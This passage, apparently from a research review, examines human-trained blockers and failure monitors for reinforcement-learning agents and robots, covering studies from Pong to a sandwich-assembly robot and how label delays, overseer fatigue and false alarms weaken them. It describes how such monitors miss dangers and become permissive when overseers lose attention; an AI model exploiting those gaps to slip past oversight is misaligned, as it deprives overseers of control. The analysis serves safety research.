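Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a human needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, each judgement took 0.8 seconds, there were 166 observations per catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The product is about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

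Human oversight took this little time only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. An agent that had already learned to avoid it would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples would then take 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 working days of eight hours each.

The overseer would see a catastrophe about once every 22 hours of watching, or roughly every third shift. Attention tends to fade when events are this rare. If the overseer wrongly blocked one safe action in 10,000, a log of 12 million observations would contain 1,200 false "unsafe" labels alongside the 120 correct ones.

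The obvious ways to save time are likely to make the labels worse. Judging each observation in 0.4 seconds would halve the labeling time but give overseers less time to think. Ten overseers could finish if each watched continuously for 11 days, but they might apply ten different standards. Saunders and colleagues calculated how much human time a longer project would take but did not measure how much worse its labels would be.

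They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which lowers $\rho$, or letting the overseer rest while the agent is far from danger. The second idea needs an algorithm that can decide when to call the overseer back without missing any dangers itself.

Blocking also made examples harder to collect in their Space Invaders run. After the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent learned to stay to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples near those two would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. This is easy in a game, but an engineer cannot place a test car in the middle of a dangerous situation on a public road.

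### Two grid worlds

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) describes blockers trained for two simpler environments. In one, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and must avoid fire. In the other, Island Navigation, the agent sees an image of an island and must avoid the water.

People watched the agent through a web interface and blocked its unsafe moves. After at most 1,000 steps, the blocker took over from them. Prakash and colleagues do not say how many people took part or how often they made mistakes.

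The researchers compared policy gradient, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, with a hybrid. The hybrid first learned to predict the results of its moves and used those predictions to plan, then continued with policy gradient. The table gives the total number of catastrophes during training.

| Environment | Learning method | Without a blocker | With a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with fire | Policy gradient | 162 | 54 |
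| Grid with fire | Hybrid | 49 | 7 |
| Island Navigation | Policy gradient | 188 | 157 |
| Island Navigation | Hybrid | 100 | 22 |

The blocker reduced catastrophes in all four comparisons, but by very different amounts. With policy gradient on the island, catastrophes fell by only 16%. In both environments, the hybrid agent without a blocker did better than the policy gradient agent with one, so the learning method mattered at least as much as the blocker.

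In Island Navigation, two blockers with similar test scores may have had very different numbers of catastrophes. On held-out data, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of planned moves caught 100% of the actions that people had blocked, and one trained on 1,000 steps of the policy gradient agent's moves caught 96%. If these are the blockers in the table, there were 22 catastrophes with the first and 157 with the second.

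Late takeovers cannot explain the gap, since people blocked each move before it happened. The held-out steps came from the same early period as the training steps, and the agents probably later reached situations that neither set covered. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to train a blocker for states the agent has never encountered. But the four-by-four grid has only 64 combinations of square and move. If the fire stayed in one place, a table with one label for each combination could have prevented all 54 catastrophes that the network failed to block.

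### Robots that call for help

Experiments with robots use realistic takeovers, but they usually rely on the overseer to define what counts as a failure. Their classifiers also tend to alert a person instead of blocking the action, but the labelling problem is the same either way.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built such a monitor as an extension of Sirius:

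1. A person watches the whole first round of work and takes over when necessary.
2. The software labels the steps just before each takeover "failure", the person's own steps "intervention", and the rest "normal". The third class keeps the person's recoveries, which often look similar to failures, out of the failure examples.
3. One network predicts 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and a classifier scores them.
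4. The robot calls for help if it looks likely to fail on five of the last ten steps, or if the situation is too unlike its demonstrations.

To test the monitor, a person watched complete runs and intervened when a state looked unsafe. The researchers then compared the person's failure steps $H$ with the monitor's failure steps $M$, using

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|},$$

the number of steps that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked. The scores were between 0.21 and 0.32 on four assembly and packing tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for three other methods.

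These scores do not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Suppose the person marked 25 steps in a run of 100. A monitor that flagged all 100 steps would score 0.25, and so would one that flagged six of the 25 and almost nothing else. As a blocker, the first would stop everything and the second would miss most of the danger. An alarm well before the takeover can also lower the score, even if the alarm was right and the person took over late.

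In the third round, the robot and person together completed between 83% and 100% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 88% for ThriftyDAgger. That result does not depend on the overseer's labels, but it includes the person's help. Only one person took part in each task, so the study cannot show how much the monitor depends on an individual's standards.

### A monitor that follows the overseer

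In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present a larger version, Sirius-Fleet, which monitors many tasks at once. They again label the segment before each takeover as a failure. After every round, they update the failure classifier on only the latest takeovers so that it follows the overseers' current view of risk.

This is sensible if the overseers' judgement improves as they get to know the robot. If they have instead become less attentive, the classifier learns to allow what they now miss. A second detector, which detects unfamiliar situations, has a similar problem. It becomes more permissive on tasks where the robot performs well, which the researchers measure by the share of human intervention. If an overseer intervened less out of boredom, the robot would therefore appear more reliable and the detector would become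 more permissive.

Sirius-Fleet's failure classifier and its detector for unfamiliar situations each detected some problems that the other missed. The table shows how well their alarms overlapped with human interventions on five simulated tasks.

| Task | Unfamiliar situations only | Failure classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a coffee mug | 85.1% | 87.0% | 99.4% |
| Moving an object from counter to cabinet | 43.1% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
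| Turning off a microwave | 54.9% | 50.0% | 74.5% |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Opening a double door | 42.8% | 63.3% | 78.4% |

Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for these tests. If an alarm from either detector counts, adding the second cannot reduce the number of interventions caught, but it may raise many more false alarms. The interventions used as correct answers again come from a person watching the robot. The study used five operators, and its researchers say larger studies should examine how differences between people affect the monitor.

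The overall success rate with a person available was above 95% in both simulation and the real world. The researchers consider the system best suited to slow tasks in which a person can easily correct mistakes by remote control, which rules out most traffic emergencies.

### Labels from a sandwich station

Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, report clearer detection figures. They work for Chef Robotics, and their two-armed robot assembles sandwiches from six ingredients. Its control software already recorded when a person was in charge, and they turned each takeover into labels as follows:

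| Time relative to the takeover | Label |
|---|---|
| More than 5 seconds before | Good |
| From 5 to 1.5 seconds before | None |
| From 1.5 seconds before to 3 seconds after | Mistake |

In EIL, leaving the doubtful stretch out of training reduces the harm from late takeovers, because the classifier can classify that stretch by its similarity to clearer examples.

Sa and colleagues trained one detector on mistakes that people had marked by hand in recordings, and another on those mistakes plus the takeover labels. They tested both on 24 held-out episodes, setting each to a false-positive rate of 5% of frames.

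| Measure | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeover labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers flagged in advance | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Average precision summarises how well the detector finds mistakes without adding false alarms, across all possible thresholds. These are large gains, but Sa and colleagues point out that the test's correct answers also come from takeovers. The detector trained on takeover labels had learned from the same kind of event that the test counted. The other detector may have done poorly partly because operators and annotators disagreed about what a mistake was. The test cannot show how many mistakes both the operator and the detector missed.

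A 5% false-positive rate could still be disruptive. The detector runs twice a second, so it would produce about six false positives a minute on average while the arms are being driven well. These may come in clusters. Requiring several positives in a row would remove some of them, but the published figures do not include alarms per hour. In the tests, the detector only alerted an operator. A blocker that stopped the robot at each false positive might make the robot unusable.

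Sa and colleagues report that the detector also lags the true failure by several seconds. If it still fires 2.4 seconds before a typical takeover, the operator probably takes over at least five seconds after the failure begins. A "mistake" label that starts 1.5 seconds before the takeover would then cover only the end of the failure. The beginning would be unlabelled or, in slow failures, labelled good.

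The experiments used more than one label window. A second setting started the "mistake" label 2 seconds before the takeover and extended the unlabelled stretch to 6 seconds. All 48 runs with takeover labels, under either setting, beat all six without them, so the result does not depend on one exact window. But the second setting also changed another part of the training, and the runs used for comparison had no takeover labels at all, so the results do not show how much damage a badly placed window does.

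In another test, Sa and colleagues counted completed sandwiches instead of takeovers. They retrained the robot's policy without the robot steps that the detector marked as failing. The retrained policy completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 for a policy trained with those steps. They acknowledge that such a difference could easily be due to chance.

### Predicting the next takeover

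WHIRL, the method in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, predicts whether the operator's pedal will put a human in control at the next step. It uses the prediction to steer the policy's training away from risky actions, not to block them. Because the pedal labels cover the whole recovery, many positive examples show a person fixing the problem rather than the robot causing it.

The researchers kept the prediction out of the task reward because it reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real risk. They also told the operator to take over only if the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object, or had lost its grip. This should remove most takeovers made out of impatience or curiosity. A program could check the workspace limits exactly, so the researchers could test at least some of the labels against an independent standard.

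With the operator's pedal disabled, the robot hand picked up a LEGO piece in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 for a similar method without the predictions. The researchers also trained the policy without the takeover penalty on two tasks, and on both it took longer to stop needing help. These results are useful for training a policy, and the success rates do not depend on the operator's judgement. But the researchers mainly measured success and the operator's workload, not how many dangers the predictor misses. They used one operator and one training run per method and task, and say that a more or less cautious operator might require recalibration.

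### When the operator stops a failure early

Late takeovers mislabel the start of a failure, and early takeovers can leave too little of the failure in the recording. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports the second problem with a monitor that uses signals from inside the robot's network. The operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in those attempts, about two seconds, came after the failure began.

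The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one (0.5 is guessing). One version of the monitor scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two real-robot tasks. To check whether the small number of attempts explained these low scores, the researchers cut a simulated dataset to the same size, for example 11 failures and 8 successes. The median scores were still between 0.86 and 1.00. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of each failure the recordings contained. The simulated attempts also came from different tasks, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

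Another monitor on the real robot had an AUROC of 0.84 and raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts. The 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.64 to 1.00, which is too wide to tell a mediocre monitor from an excellent one.

Marking when each failure began may be a better use of a reviewer's time than collecting more runs. *FailureSpot* (2026) trains a failure detector first on weakly labeled runs and then on a smaller set with the time of failure marked. The researchers varied the first set from 20% to 80% of the runs and the second from 0% to 20%. Enlarging either set helped, but adding marked times helped substantially more. They chose to mark 15% of the runs as a reasonable balance between labeling effort and performance. The study covers failure detection in general and does not test takeover labels, but it supports having people review part of a takeover log to mark when hazards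 began.

### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies deliberately adds realistic delays or inconsistent standards to a blocker's labels and then counts the dangers the blocker lets through. The closest are the Road Runner experiment, which used corrected labels but had no control, and *ValueFormer*, which used two label windows but had no independent record of when each mistake began. Zhu and colleagues tested delayed takeovers, but they trained policies rather than blockers.

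Pong would be a good place to start, because a program can calculate the true label of every frame from the position of the paddle. Researchers could have people oversee the game at full speed and compare their blocks with the true labels. They could then train several blockers on the same frames, keeping the number of wrong labels the same but varying their pattern: random errors, late reactions, a mixture of strict and lenient overseers, or one kind of approach to the zone that every overseer misses. They would need to test each blocker on agents that keep learning, since the early Road Runner blocker failed only after 16 million frames. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show how much of any difference between blockers was due to chance.
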